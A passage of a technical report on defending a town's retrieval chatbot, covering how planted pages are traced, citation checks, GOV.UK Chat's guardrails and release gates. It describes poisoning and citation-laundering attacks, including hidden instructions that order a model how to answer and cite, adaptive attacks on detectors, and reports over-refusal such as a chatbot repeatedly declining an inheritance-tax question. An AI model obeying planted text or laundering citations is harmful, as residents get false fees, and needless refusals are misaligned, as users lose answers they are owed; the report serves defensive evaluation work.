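When a resident reports a wrong fee, the town needs to find every document that could cause the error. The deletion test described earlier shows which of the five retrieved passages caused it, but once the town removes those, the chatbot may retrieve another planted page in their place. RAGOrigin, the tracing system in *Who Taught the Lie?*, therefore searches further down the ranking.

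It gives the model passages 1 to 5, then 6 to 10, and so on, and checks whether each batch produces the same wrong answer. It stops when only half of the batches do. If the first batch gives 90 euros and the second gives 60, it stops there and examines all ten passages. Each passage gets three scores:

- how similar its embedding is to the question's;
- how well a language model can predict the question after reading the passage;
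- how well the model can predict the wrong answer after reading the passage and the question.

The program puts these scores on a common scale, averages them and sorts the passages into two groups. It flags the group with the higher average as planted.

Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin on nine attacks and five collections of questions, with five planted texts per question. It wrongly flagged at most 3% of the genuine texts it examined and missed at most 1% of the planted ones. After they removed the flagged texts, the attacks almost never worked. Tracing one answer took about two seconds on a powerful server and cost less than a tenth of a cent.

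RAGOrigin's developers also tested it against three attacks designed to defeat it. One added a genuine text to each planted one, another added a planted text about a different question, and the third added a string designed to lower the last two scores. On Natural Questions, RAGOrigin still sorted at least 97% of the texts correctly. This is better evidence than most defences have, although the developers designed the attacks themselves. An older tracing system, RAGForensics, uses a language model to judge which texts are responsible. It missed 61–80% of the planted texts in four attacks that make a chatbot refuse to answer, because instructions in those texts misled that model as well.

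RAGOrigin always divides the passages into two groups, so it may flag a document even when the model itself made the mistake. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking the model the same question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, the documents are probably not the cause. This check identified 97% of the wrong answers that arose without an attack. To use any such system, the town has to save each question and answer, the passages retrieved and the version of the index, because the documents may have changed by the time a resident complains.

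Attackers can also file false complaints. Someone who wants the council's fees page removed from the index could report the correct fee as an error and let the tracing system find the page that supports it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend that a person check each report. The town could hide a flagged association page at once, but a council page should stay in the index until an employee confirms that it is wrong.

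## Checking citations before an answer is shown

The chatbot can also check each citation before the resident sees the answer, whereas tracing a wrong answer starts only after someone has noticed it. An existence check tests whether the search retrieved the cited source. A support check tests whether the cited passage backs the claim. A causal check removes passages one at a time to see whether the cited one determined the claim.

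| Citation failure | Existence check | Support check | Causal check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source doesn't exist | Catches it | Not needed | Not needed |
| The source exists but doesn't support the claim | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it if another passage had more influence |
| An attacker wrote the source, and the model cites it faithfully | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| The model repeats a false claim because the source looks official | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

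If the town's chatbot takes a false fee from a planted page and cites that page, all three checks pass, because the page exists, contains the claim and is where the chatbot got it. The town therefore has to rely on its controls over the collection and the ranking.

### Looking up the source

For the town's chatbot, the existence check takes a few lines of code that reject any label other than A to E. A chatbot that searches the web can likewise reject any link that the search did not return, which keeps made-up links out of its answers.

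The check is harder when an answer names a work that the search didn't retrieve, such as a study it mentions in passing. Asking a language model whether the work exists is unreliable. *GhostCite* (2026) describes a test in which 13 models judged 100 references, half of them invalid, with online search switched on. They were right 38% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing.

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, got better results on references to machine-learning papers. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91% of the false references and wrongly flagged 15% of the genuine ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a lookup tool caught 99% but wrongly flagged 43%, because models with such tools tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it. The best system used a fixed program to look up every reference and passed only the unclear cases to a model. It caught 99% and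 wrongly flagged about 4%, but this is a best case because the researchers developed the program together with the test.

### Judging whether the passage supports the claim

A support check splits the answer into claims and pairs each claim with its cited passage. A second model then judges whether the passage entails the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. This model can be a small one trained on pairs of texts to estimate the probability that the first entails the second, or a general language model with written instructions. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o, which read one sentence and one passage at a time and chose between full, partial and no support.

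Thakur and colleagues score these verdicts as 1, 0.5 and 0. With at most one citation per sentence, the two usual measures are

citation precision = sum of the scores / sentences with a citation

citation recall = sum of the scores / all sentences

Suppose an answer about parking permits has four sentences. The cited passage fully supports the first, partly supports the second and doesn't support the third. The fourth has no citation. If partial support counts as half, precision is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5 over the three cited sentences, and recall is 1.5 / 4 = 0.375 over all four. Poor citations lower both scores, and recall also falls when citations are missing.

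These averages help compare two versions of a chatbot. The program needs the verdict on each claim to decide whether to show an answer, because one misstated fee can cost a resident money even if the rest of the answer is right.

### How accurate the judges are

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *CiteEval* that entailment alone is a poor measure of citation quality. A judge that reads only the cited passage can't tell whether the search also found a more reliable one. Some sentences also need no citation, such as one that repeats the question. In their sample of answers, people traced 13% of the sentences to something other than the retrieved passages. Their method uses GPT-4o to set such sentences aside, then rates the citations in the rest against everything the search retrieved. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.73, compared with 0.41 for an older entailment measure. The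 human ratings covered faults such as redundant citations as well as missing support, so an operator can't use the 0.73 to estimate how many unsupported claims would get through.

Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human judges on about 10,900 pairs of sentences and passages. GPT-4o and the judges chose the same label for 56% of pairs when the judges worked alone, and for 72% when the judges saw GPT-4o's label first. The judges also made mistakes, often because they overlooked a sentence in the middle of a passage. Another person reviewed 537 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original judge about a third of the time.

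GPT-4o was also more lenient than people. Of the 6,742 pairs that people judged alone, they found no support in 2,338, while GPT-4o found none in 1,211. It sometimes chose "partial support" when the passage only shared a theme with the sentence. Laundered citations often fit this description. The town's parking guide, for example, covers resident permits but doesn't give the fee. The town should therefore accept only full support for fees and deadlines.

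A judge that does well on one kind of answer may fail on another. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) measured how often a judge scores a supported claim above an unsupported one, where guessing gives 0.5. One entailment model scored 0.90 on short factual claims but only 0.53 on a set of long answers. On a different set of long answers, it scored 0.80, the best of the eight automatic measures. Claude Opus 4.8, used as a judge, scored between 0.73 and 0.92 across four sets, but it cost about 100 times as much as the automatic measures and gave no usable score for 15% of the items.

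Ding and colleagues also found that two language models from different companies agreed with each other far more than they did with people, so a second model's agreement is weak evidence that a verdict is right. Results on scientific papers are no better. *RefVerifier* (2026) reports 71% accuracy in sorting citations from eight manuscripts into four levels of support.

The town has to test the judge on its own material. An employee could take 200 claims from real answers, change a fee or a date in half of them, and count how many altered claims the judge passes and how many true ones it rejects. A much simpler program can require every fee, date and phone number in a claim to appear in the cited passage. It would stop "90 euros a year (B)" without any model, but it would also reject a correct sum, such as 120 euros for two permits.

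### CiteShade's test of the support check

Guo tested a support check on the citation-laundering attack described earlier. A separate language model strictly judged whether each cited source supported its claim. Each row of the table covers 100 questions, all answered by the reference model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

| Third document in the prompt | Answers with citations | Rejected | Laundered answers | Laundered answers that passed |
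|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original document | 49 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| One sentence that states the false answer | 44 | 29 | 5 | 1 |
| Text that orders the model to answer and cite as told | 47 | 31 | 13 | 1 |
| Full attack | 46 | 37 | 13 | 2 |

The check stopped 11 of the 13 laundered answers under the full attack. But it also rejected 29 of 49 answers (59%) when there was no attack, and Guo concludes that nobody could use it.

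The 59% figure depends as much on this checker and this model as on support checks in general. Many of the errors came from sentences such as "this information is from [S2]", which contain no claim to judge. Guo warns that skipping such sentences would create a loophole, since the attack adds a sentence of the same kind. Instead, a program can attach the label to the preceding claim and judge that claim. The sentence the attack adds does state the false answer, so the program can remove the mention of the source and judge the rest. Xu and colleagues' method was also good at recognising sentences that need no citation, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.957.

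The questions also made the task harder, because most of them require facts from two sources and the checker compared each claim with one source at a time. A true claim that combines two facts can therefore fail against each source. Recall is usually measured by joining all the cited passages before judging the claim.

Some of the rejected answers were also unsound. Without an attack, the reference model's answer matched the expected one for only 46% of the questions. Guo counted every rejection as a mistake, although some of the 29 citations may have been unsupported. With a stronger model and a better judge, fewer good answers should be rejected, but probably still too many for some chatbots. When Onweller and colleagues tested web research reports, the cited pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, so even a perfect judge would have rejected many claims.

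### Whether a support check can work in principle

Guo also argues that a better checker wouldn't solve the problem, because a support check examines only the cited source. In a laundered answer, that source is genuine and contains nothing that distinguishes an attack from an honest mistake.

That is true, but the check can still protect readers. By Guo's own definition, a laundered answer cites a source that doesn't support its claim, so a working support check will reject it, as this one did in 11 of 13 cases. When the answer is rejected, the resident doesn't see the false fee, whether it came from an attacker or a model error.

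The check can't identify where the false fee came from. The planted page stays in the index, and the next answer may cite it faithfully and pass. The town therefore needs to record the rejected answers and investigate them.

Reading only the cited source also keeps instructions hidden in other pages from reaching the judge directly. If the answer cites the council's page, for example, the judge never reads the planted page. This doesn't help when the answer cites the planted page itself.

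### Why repairing a citation can hide an attack

When a claim fails the support check, the program can block it or look for a better source. In *CiteFix*, Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) developed ways to find one. Their program splits the answer into factual points, compares each point with every retrieved document, and changes the citation to the most similar document, without changing the answer's text.

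Checking citations works well for accidental errors. For one model, about 80% of the facts that readers couldn't verify were in the retrieved documents, but the model had cited the wrong one. A method based mainly on shared words raised that model's share of correctly cited facts by 13.6% and took about 0.015 seconds per fact. The same method made another model's citations worse. The test used only 50 questions, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

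During an attack, the repair can remove the only warning sign. Suppose the chatbot writes "90 euros a year (B)", and the program finds that the planted page, P, is the closest match and changes the label to P. The citation is now faithful and would pass a support check, but the resident still gets the false fee. Guo makes the same objection to such repairs.

A repair that counts shared words could itself credit a false claim to a trusted source. Take the claim "A resident parking permit costs 90 euros a year". The council's sentence "A resident permit costs 60 euros a year" shares six different words with it, while a planted sentence, "Residents pay 90 euros", shares only two, so the program would credit the false fee to the council. The town should therefore run the support check again after every repair and keep the original citation in its records.

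### Finding out which passage determined the claim

Guo's causal check uses the deletion method from the tests of misleading citations, but applies it to every answer before the reader sees it.

1. The model writes an answer from all k passages, and the program saves the probabilities of the possible words at each point.
2. The program removes one passage, runs the model again and measures how much the probabilities change. This is the passage's overall influence, Δ. The program repeats the step for each passage and ignores the citation labels.
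3. It compares the cited passage, b, with the most influential one:

   citation gap = max(Δ₁, Δ₂, …, Δₖ) − Δ_b

4. If the gap is above a threshold, the program removes the most influential passage and has the model write a new answer.

Suppose the town's chatbot writes "90 euros a year (B)". The planted page has an influence of 2.4, the parking guide (B) has 0.1 and every other passage has less than 0.5 (invented figures). The gap is 2.4 − 0.1 = 2.3. The program removes the planted page, so the model can answer from the council's pages. If the chatbot had cited the planted page, the gap would have been zero and the false fee would have passed the check.

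Guo set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the gaps in answers without an attack. For the reference model the threshold was zero, so the program flagged any answer whose cited source wasn't the most influential.

For k retrieved passages, the check runs the model k + 1 times, which means four runs for Guo's three documents and six for the town's five passages. Each flagged answer needs another run. If every run cost as much as an ordinary question, the town's 10 euros a day would pay for about 166 questions instead of 1,000. The actual increase in cost should be smaller, since scoring a finished answer takes less computation than writing one. A faster version that tests only the two most promising passages caught five of the 13 laundered answers under the full attack, while the complete check caught six.

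If the provider doesn't supply the model's probabilities, estimating them from repeated answers would be far too slow and expensive for a live chatbot. To check one answer, the town would pay for 20 answers to each of six versions of the prompt, or 120 in total.

### Results of the causal check

The table gives Guo's results for the reference model on MultiModalQA. The adaptive attacker makes the trusted source more influential by adding a short quotation from it to the planted page.

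| Attack | Laundered answers flagged | False-positive rate | Laundering before the check | Laundering after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One false sentence | 33% | 11.4% | 6% | 4% |
| Direct order | 77% | 6.4% | 13% | 3% |
| Full attack | 46% | 15.2% | 13% | 7% |
| Full attack by an adaptive attacker | 43% | Not reported | 21% | 12% |

The check roughly halved laundering under the full attack. Without an attack, the share of correct answers stayed at 46%. In about 40% of the flagged cases, the new answer was correct.

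Most of the misses are the laundered answers in which the cited source had the greatest overall influence, so the gap was zero. Guo suggests measuring influence on the factual content alone, which might catch more of these answers, but hasn't tested it.

The adaptive attacker's quotation produced more laundered answers before the check ran. The check still stopped a little under half of them, so the attacker didn't become much harder to detect. But the 12% that remained is almost as much as the ordinary attack achieved with no defence.

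The check was of little use on Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, the models that cite most, because the source they cited often wasn't the most influential one even without an attack. A threshold above most of these ordinary gaps in influence caught no laundering, while a threshold of zero gave false-positive rates of 28% to 45%. Many of these false alarms may be what Wallat and colleagues call correct but unfaithful citations, where the passage supports the claim but the model relied on something else.

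Rewarding models for correct answers doesn't seem to reduce such citations, though better training might. Khan and Bhuyan compared their base model with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it this way. They again copied a few words of each answer into a different passage. On the Natural Questions set, the citation moved to that passage for 14% of claims with the base model and for 13% to 15% with the agents. One agent did slightly worse than the base model on all four sets of questions. The experiment could have missed a difference of a few percentage points, but it rules out a large improvement. Developers would have to reward faithful citations directly.

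### How many alarms would be false

Guo's full attack laundered 13% of the reference model's answers on MultiModalQA. On a real service the share would normally be tiny, and that changes what an alarm means. Suppose 1 in 1,000 cited answers is laundered, and the causal check performs as it did under the full attack:

false alarms per 1,000 answers = 0.152 × 999 ≈ 152

laundered answers caught per 1,000 answers = 0.46 × 1 = 0.46

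The town would get about 330 false alarms for each laundered answer it caught, and would still miss about half of the laundered answers. If an employee needed three minutes to review each alarm, the alarms from 1,000 answers would take more than seven and a half hours.

The 0.152 probably overstates the problem in normal use, because every prompt in that run contained a planted document. Guo chose the threshold so that about 5% of answers without an attack would exceed it. That rate would produce about 50 false alarms per 1,000 answers, or about 110 for each laundered answer caught. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-positive rate would have to fall below 0.05%.

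Kim and colleagues found the same difficulty with invented references. If 2% of references are false, the best independent tool they compared finds one false reference for every six to ten it flags.

The program can respond to an alarm by writing a new answer automatically, without an employee, but a false alarm would then remove the most influential passage, which could be the council's own fees page. It is better to run the causal check only on answers that fail the support check. By then the support check has already kept the false claim from the resident, and the causal check can identify the page that may have caused it. The town should also count the alarms about each passage. Alarms spread over many passages are probably noise, but 30 in a week about one association page are a good reason to read it.

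### What readers can see

The town can help residents check an answer by printing the relevant source sentence beside each claim. A program should copy the sentence from the index, because a model might change the words. A resident who reads "90 euros a year (B)" would then see beside it a sentence about who qualifies for a permit, with no fee in it. If the program finds no sentence that supports the claim, it should leave out the claim and the citation.

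A quotation doesn't expose a planted page, because the page does contain the figure of 90 euros. Showing the publisher's name can help, as long as it comes from the town's indexing records and not from the page's own heading. A resident who sees "Neighbourhood association, added on Tuesday" has a reason to look for the council's figure.

Xu and colleagues point out that commercial search products such as Perplexity show readers only the cited sources. A resident who saw only the planted page wouldn't know that the search had also found the council's fee of 60 euros. Telling the model to mention such conflicts isn't enough. Guo tested a prompt that included this instruction and required a citation after every claim, but laundering by direct order was more common than with the standard prompt. For fees, a program can compare the figures in the retrieved passages. If they differ, the website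 can show both 60 and 90 euros, each with its publisher's name and the sentence it came from.

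## Setting the evaluation gates a release must pass

Every defence described so far lets some failures through, so the town has to decide how many it will accept in a new version of its chatbot. An evaluation gate is a test result that the new version must reach before release. The town should choose the threshold before it sees any results, because people easily find reasons to accept a disappointing number once a launch date is near.

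The gates need five things:

- a fixed set of ordinary questions with known answers, to measure whether the chatbot is useful;
- a set of attacks, to measure how often each kind succeeds;
- a threshold for each measure;
- a rule on who may override a failed gate, with the reason in writing;
- a rerun whenever the model, the prompt, the index or the retrieval settings change.

Even a small fixed set of test questions can help developers. *Building an Impact Assessment Assistant part 3* (2025) describes a chatbot for which a team of economists wrote 60 questions with model answers and sources. The developers used them to judge each change to the prompt and the design. Rerunning the questions matters because changes that look harmless can do damage. For example, Guo's rule that a model must cite a source after every claim made laundering by direct order more common.

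### How GOV.UK Chat answers a question

The Government Digital Service (GDS), the part of Britain's technology ministry (DSIT) that runs GOV.UK, has published much of the design and history of its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, which answers only from guidance on that site. According to DSIT's October 2025 record, a filter starts with more than 700,000 pages and removes types of document that are likely to contain personal data or don't suit a chatbot, leaving about 100,000 pages. A program then splits these at their headings into about 700,000 chunks, or passages.

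Each question then goes through several steps:

1. A program looks for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and rejects the question if it finds any.
2. A language model checks for jailbreaking, meaning an attempt to trick the chatbot into a harmful or inappropriate reply.
3. A model sorts the question by type, such as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that the guidance can answer.
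4. The search compares embeddings and then re-ranks the results using information about each page, including its document type.
5. A Claude model from Anthropic writes an answer from the passages and cites the pages it used.
6. Another call to a model checks the finished answer against a list of rules, and the user sees the answer only if it passes.

The re-ranking in step 4 is a working example of ranking by authority. According to GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), staff reviewed every document type on GOV.UK and drew up weights that favour current and relevant pages. *Output guardrails* records that the developers added step 6, a check on the answer, because red-teaming in 2024 exposed problems they didn't believe they could fix by rewording the prompt.

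### Six criteria and one rule

GDS judges each version by six criteria:

- groundedness: the answer strictly follows the retrieved content;
- relevance and answer rate: the chatbot addresses the question, and handles questions outside its scope correctly;
- factual accuracy: every fact agrees with GOV.UK;
- factual completeness: the answer includes all the necessary details;
- reliability: performance and answers are consistent;
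- reputational safety: the chatbot avoids inappropriate or inaccurate content that would embarrass the government.

Each change had to aim to improve at least one criterion without compromising any other. This rule stops developers from raising accuracy by having the chatbot refuse more questions, or raising speed by allowing more errors. But taken literally, it would block almost every change. Even if a change has no real effect, each measured score has roughly an even chance of falling slightly. If the six scores varied independently, the chance that none of them fell would be 1 in 2⁶, or about 1.6%. An operator who adopts the rule therefore needs to state how large a fall counts, such as 3 percentage points.

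It also helps to ask both versions the same questions and read the answers that changed. Suppose that out of 200 questions, the new version gets 12 wrong that the old one got right, and 6 right that the old one got wrong. The score has fallen by 3 points, which could easily be chance. Reading those 18 pairs of answers may reveal a cause that isn't visible in the score.

The criteria would do little to protect against a false page on GOV.UK itself, because an answer that repeated the page's claims would be grounded in the retrieved content and agree with GOV.UK.

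### From a dozen users to the whole app

GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes opening the chatbot to more people over five phases, the first three of them internal. Colleagues from across government tried to break the system before a dozen users tested it, and GDS then invited 1,000 people to a private pilot. Nearly 70% of the 157 people surveyed found the answers useful, but accuracy fell short of what GOV.UK required. Some users also dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

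| Date | Who could use it | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Government staff, then a dozen users, then 1,000 invited users | Not published |
| From November 2024 | Invited users of a web version | 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions |
| October 2025 | Test users of the GOV.UK app, capped at 2,000 | 641 people asked 2,670 questions in four weeks |
| 26 March 2026 | All users of the app, without publicity | More than 7,800 people asked more than 15,000 questions by mid-May |
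| 14 May 2026 | All users of the app, with an official launch | Not published |

A soft launch ran between the last two dates. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) says the team used this period to watch real use and confirm that the safety measures worked. The app had 563,000 registered users when the chatbot arrived, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, and they have to opt in to use the chatbot. In August 2026, GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called the chatbot experimental.

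Stages like these expose rarer faults as the number of questions grows, though someone still has to notice them. A fault that affects 1 question in 1,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing in 100 test questions, but should appear about 15 times in 15,000 live ones.

The thresholds can also tighten from stage to stage. In 2024 the team accepted that its answer check might miss some inappropriate messages, because the pilot was closed. The same miss rate would be harder to defend in an app that anyone can download.

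Government specialists, including the AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body that studies the risks of advanced AI, tested the chatbot before these releases. AISI's testers and an IT security review found it resilient overall, but DSIT says neither could guarantee that every jailbreak would fail. In a reply published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister lists Anthropic as another partner in this work.

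### Which results and thresholds are public

GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. Assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Many of the inaccurate answers addressed only part of the question. The guardrails blocked all 508 jailbreak attempts in the two pilots, about one for every 52 questions. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average.

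The accuracy gain came from better models as well as the team's own work, so it can't be credited to any one change. The response time is partly due to the safety guardrails. GDS would like to show the start of an answer while the model is still writing the rest, but some of the guardrails would need a redesign first.

These results don't show an outsider what would have stopped the release. GDS's accounts of the design, the pilots and the launch give no pass mark for any of the six criteria. They also don't describe a test with planted documents or crowding, and they report only that the system coped comfortably with demand. The unpublished security reviews may have covered some of this. Leaving out planted documents is easier to defend for a closed collection than it would be for the town's, but crowding and floods of questions can affect a closed collection too.

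### How many trials a threshold needs

A test uses a sample of questions, so the measured failure rate differs from the true one by chance. For a measured rate p in n trials, a common estimate of the range is the Wilson interval:

range = ( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

With z = 1.96, the method gives a range that contains the true rate about 95% of the time. Guo's full attack laundered 13 of 100 answers, so p = 0.13, n = 100, and the range runs from about 8% to 21%. A second version that laundered 9 of 100 might therefore be no better than the first.

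A test with no failures doesn't establish a rate of zero. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result still reasonably allows:

highest rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

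An operator who wants to rule out a failure rate above 1% needs about 300 trials with no failures, or about 473 if one failure is allowed. A gate that allows no failures also sometimes blocks good versions. A chatbot that fails once in 1,000 answers has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 trials, so the town should expect some good releases to be delayed.

By the same formula, GOV.UK Chat's 508 blocked attempts would allow a success rate of up to 0.6%. That figure holds only if the attempts resemble those of future attackers and GDS counted every attempt, including any that its detection missed. The 90% accuracy figure looks more reliable. If it comes from the 1,338 answers that GDS reviewed in the app study, the range is only about 88.3% to 91.5%.

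Repeating a question doesn't replace asking more questions. Suppose the town asks 15 questions 20 times each and gets 300 clean answers. Answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than answers to 300 different ones:

effective trials = all trials / (1 + (repeats per question − 1) × correlation between repeats)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 answers are equivalent to about 29 independent trials (300 / (1 + 19 × 0.5)), so the failure rate across residents' questions could be as high as 10%.

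Testers still need to repeat each question to measure how much the answers vary. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to five general chatbots every day for ten weeks. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* gives an example. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots on some days correctly answered 2025, the year the women's team won the European Championship, but on other days answered 2022. A chatbot with a fixed index may vary less, but spreading the test over several days costs nothing extra.

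### Why an average hides an attack on one question

Suppose the town's set of 300 ordinary questions includes one about the price of a resident permit, and the chatbot answers 276 correctly. An attacker then plants a page that makes it give the wrong price every time. The score falls from 92.0% to 91.7%. No sensible threshold for the average would catch this drop, because scores ordinarily vary more than that between runs. But if 5% of residents' questions are about that price, the attack makes 5% of the chatbot's answers to residents false.

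The questions where a failure would do the most harm therefore need their own thresholds. The town picks ten, such as the permit fee, the deadline for school places and the number to call about a gas leak, and asks each 300 times. At 1 cent per answer, the 3,000 answers cost 30 euros. A version that passes has a failure rate below about 1% on each of the ten, at least for the wordings the town tested.

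GDS warns against fixes aimed at particular questions, because GOV.UK Chat has to work across all the published guidance. That advice is sound for fixes, but it doesn't apply to tests, because testing one question doesn't change the chatbot.

If attacks using planted pages succeed on 6 of 100 questions, the tester should also check whether those six share a subject, such as allotments, that an attacker could target.

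### When the judge makes mistakes

Most teams use a language model to mark answers because nobody wants to read thousands of them before every release. GDS's *govuk-chat-evaluation*, a public set of tools, does this. Each task takes a file of questions and expected outputs, runs one component of the chatbot, and compares its output with the expected one. The judges can include Amazon's Nova models, while Claude models, from a different company, write the answers. This may reduce the risk that a judge favours its own style, but it doesn't make the verdicts reliable.

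The town can correct a measured failure rate if it knows how often the judge errs. Let c be the share of real failures that the judge catches, and f the share of sound answers that it wrongly fails. Then

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (c − f)

If the judge catches 90% of failures (c = 0.90) and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable answers (f = 0.05), a measured failure rate of 13% corresponds to a true rate of 0.08 / 0.85, or 9.4%. Missed failures matter more when the judge reports no failures. If it catches only 80% of failures, 300 trials with none reported are too few to support a limit of 1%, and the town needs about 375.

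To estimate c and f, people have to mark a sample of the same answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the sample has to include enough real failures of each kind. AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes a test of AskMax, an airport's chatbot, in which one of the testing companies used a separate judge for each category of risk and tuned each judge to criteria the company had discussed with the airport.

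The judge's model and instructions should stay the same from one version of the chatbot to the next. If the judge has to change, the town can have the new judge mark the old answers again so that the scores remain comparable. The town therefore needs to save the answers as well as the marks.

### Test questions and attacks that wear out

A fixed set of test questions becomes less useful as developers work with it, because they see which ones fail and adjust the prompt until those pass, without necessarily improving anything else. The town can keep two sets, one for daily work and a hidden one that only the tester sees, for use shortly before a release. After each release, the town can replace some of the hidden questions with new ones from the logs.

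DSIT keeps GOV.UK Chat's test sets private, which protects them but stops outsiders from repeating the tests. The ODI (Open Data Institute) instead publishes CitizenQuery-UK, a set of questions that citizens might ask the government, and plans to refresh it regularly. An operator can use a public set for comparison and a private one to decide whether a release passes.

Fixed attacks become outdated as tests faster than questions do, because a defence can learn to stop those particular texts while an attacker writes new ones. Guo's adaptive attacker, for example, got more laundered answers past the causal check than the fixed attack did. An attacker's chance of success also grows with repeated attempts. If each new version of a planted page has a 3% chance of working, which 100 trials without a successful attack can't rule out, an attacker who tries 20 unrelated versions has a 1 − 0.97²⁰ =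 46% chance that at least one works.

The test should therefore include a person who knows the defences and has a fixed time, perhaps two days, to get past them. That person should also have the chatbot's prompts. GDS published most of GOV.UK Chat's code but withheld the prompts, partly because jailbreaking tests had shown that access to them would give an attacker a significant advantage (GDS, *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat*, 2025). Keeping prompts secret is worthwhile, but they can leak, and a test run without them would then have overstated the chatbot's safety.

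### Refusals that make a chatbot look safe

A chatbot that declined every question would pass every attack test. Less extreme cases are easy to miss. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly. The developers make it more cautious, and it now declines 15 of the 20 questions it used to get wrong and 10 of the 80 it used to get right. Accuracy among the answers it gives rises from 80% to 93% (70 of 75), but the number of correct answers falls from 80 to 70.

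For this reason, the town should count correct answers as a share of all answerable questions. GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If its 90% accuracy applies only to the answers it gives, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer. The team has tried to raise the answer rate by having the chatbot ask users to clarify ambiguous questions.

After the launch, a writer for the consumer organisation Which? asked the chatbot how to reduce inheritance tax. Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot* reports that the chatbot repeatedly declined to answer, even when the writer reworded the question. One refusal was because the answer it had prepared might be unclear, misleading or a form of professional advice. The chatbot's designers told it not to give advice, so they might count these refusals as correct, but the user got no answer. The AI Verify Foundation test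 listed such over-refusal as a risk alongside harmful content and invented facts.

Attack tests and ordinary questions should run on the same version of the chatbot with the same settings. Otherwise a team could pass the attack tests with strict guardrails and the ordinary questions with loose ones.

### Running the tests on every change

Developers skip tests that take a day of manual work, but automated tools make it practical to run at least part of the set whenever someone changes the prompt or the settings. Promptfoo is one such tool. It is open-source, and its guide *How to red team RAG applications* explains the procedure. The developer writes a configuration file that names the chatbot, its purpose, the kinds of failure to look for and the methods of attack. A short script connects the tool to the chatbot's search and language model. The tool then generates test questions, sends them,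 marks the answers and produces a report. A team can have its build server, the computer that assembles each new version, run these tests automatically and reject the version if too many fail.

The guide has gaps in all three areas this report covers. It doesn't test whether citations support claims, how many of the top-k results come from one source, or how the chatbot behaves under load. Its test for instructions hidden in documents puts the hostile text directly into the prompt, so it can't measure whether the search would have retrieved that text. For poisoned collections, the guide recommends looking for many kinds of harmful answers, but it doesn't plant any poisoned documents in the index.

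Simple pass rules can also mislead. One of the guide's examples fails any answer that contains the words "account balance". This rule would fail a refusal that used those words and pass an answer that revealed the balance without them. Another example uses 20 tests, but even if all 20 pass, the true failure rate could still be 14%.

The script can return the retrieved passages along with the answer, so the town can calculate recall and source share itself in the same run. The town would keep the planted documents in a private copy of the index and use a separate program for the load test. It could reasonably run 50 ordinary questions and 50 attacks on every change, and the full set before a release.

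The index needs a different testing schedule. When a department publishes a page on GOV.UK, the publishing system automatically sends it to GOV.UK Chat's index. GDS's *Suitability of using Search API V2 for retrieval* (2025) describes how programs split the page, compute the embeddings and store them. Nobody could run a full test for every new page, so a practical rule is to test the critical questions every day and rerun the full set when the town adds a publisher or changes which document types it includes. GOV.UK Chat sets which document types it includes in a single configuration file, according to GDS's *Which GOV.UK Content is used in Chat Search*, so a change to that file could trigger the tests.

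A rented model can change too. GOV.UK Chat's 2025 record gives a model identifier that includes a date, which ties the test results to one version. The town should ask its provider for a fixed version and rerun all the tests before moving to a new one.

### A gate table for the town's chatbot

All the figures in the table below are invented for illustration. The town wants to release a version with a new language model. Each threshold applies to the less favourable end of the 95% range, so a small sample is unlikely to pass by luck. Where there were no failures, the figure comes from the formula for clean trials.

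| Gate | Test | Threshold | Result | Less favourable end | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary usefulness | 300 questions that the index can answer | At least 85% correct | 276 correct | 88% | Pass |
| Unnecessary refusals | The same 300 questions | At most 8% declined | 9 declined | 6% | Pass |
| Critical questions | 10 questions, 300 times each | At most 1% wrong for each question | None wrong | 1% | Pass |
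| Laundered citations | One planted page for each of 100 questions | At most 5% of answers shown | None shown | 3% | Pass |
| Planted claims cited faithfully | The same 100 questions | At most 15% of answers shown | 6 shown | 12% | Pass |
| Crowding | Five false pages per question, spread over three websites, for 100 questions | At least 75% still correct | 71 correct | 61% | Fail |
| Jamming | One blocker for each of 100 questions | At least 75% still answered | 88 answered | 80% | Pass |
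| Limits on use | The ten conditions of the load test | All ten met | All ten met | – | Pass |

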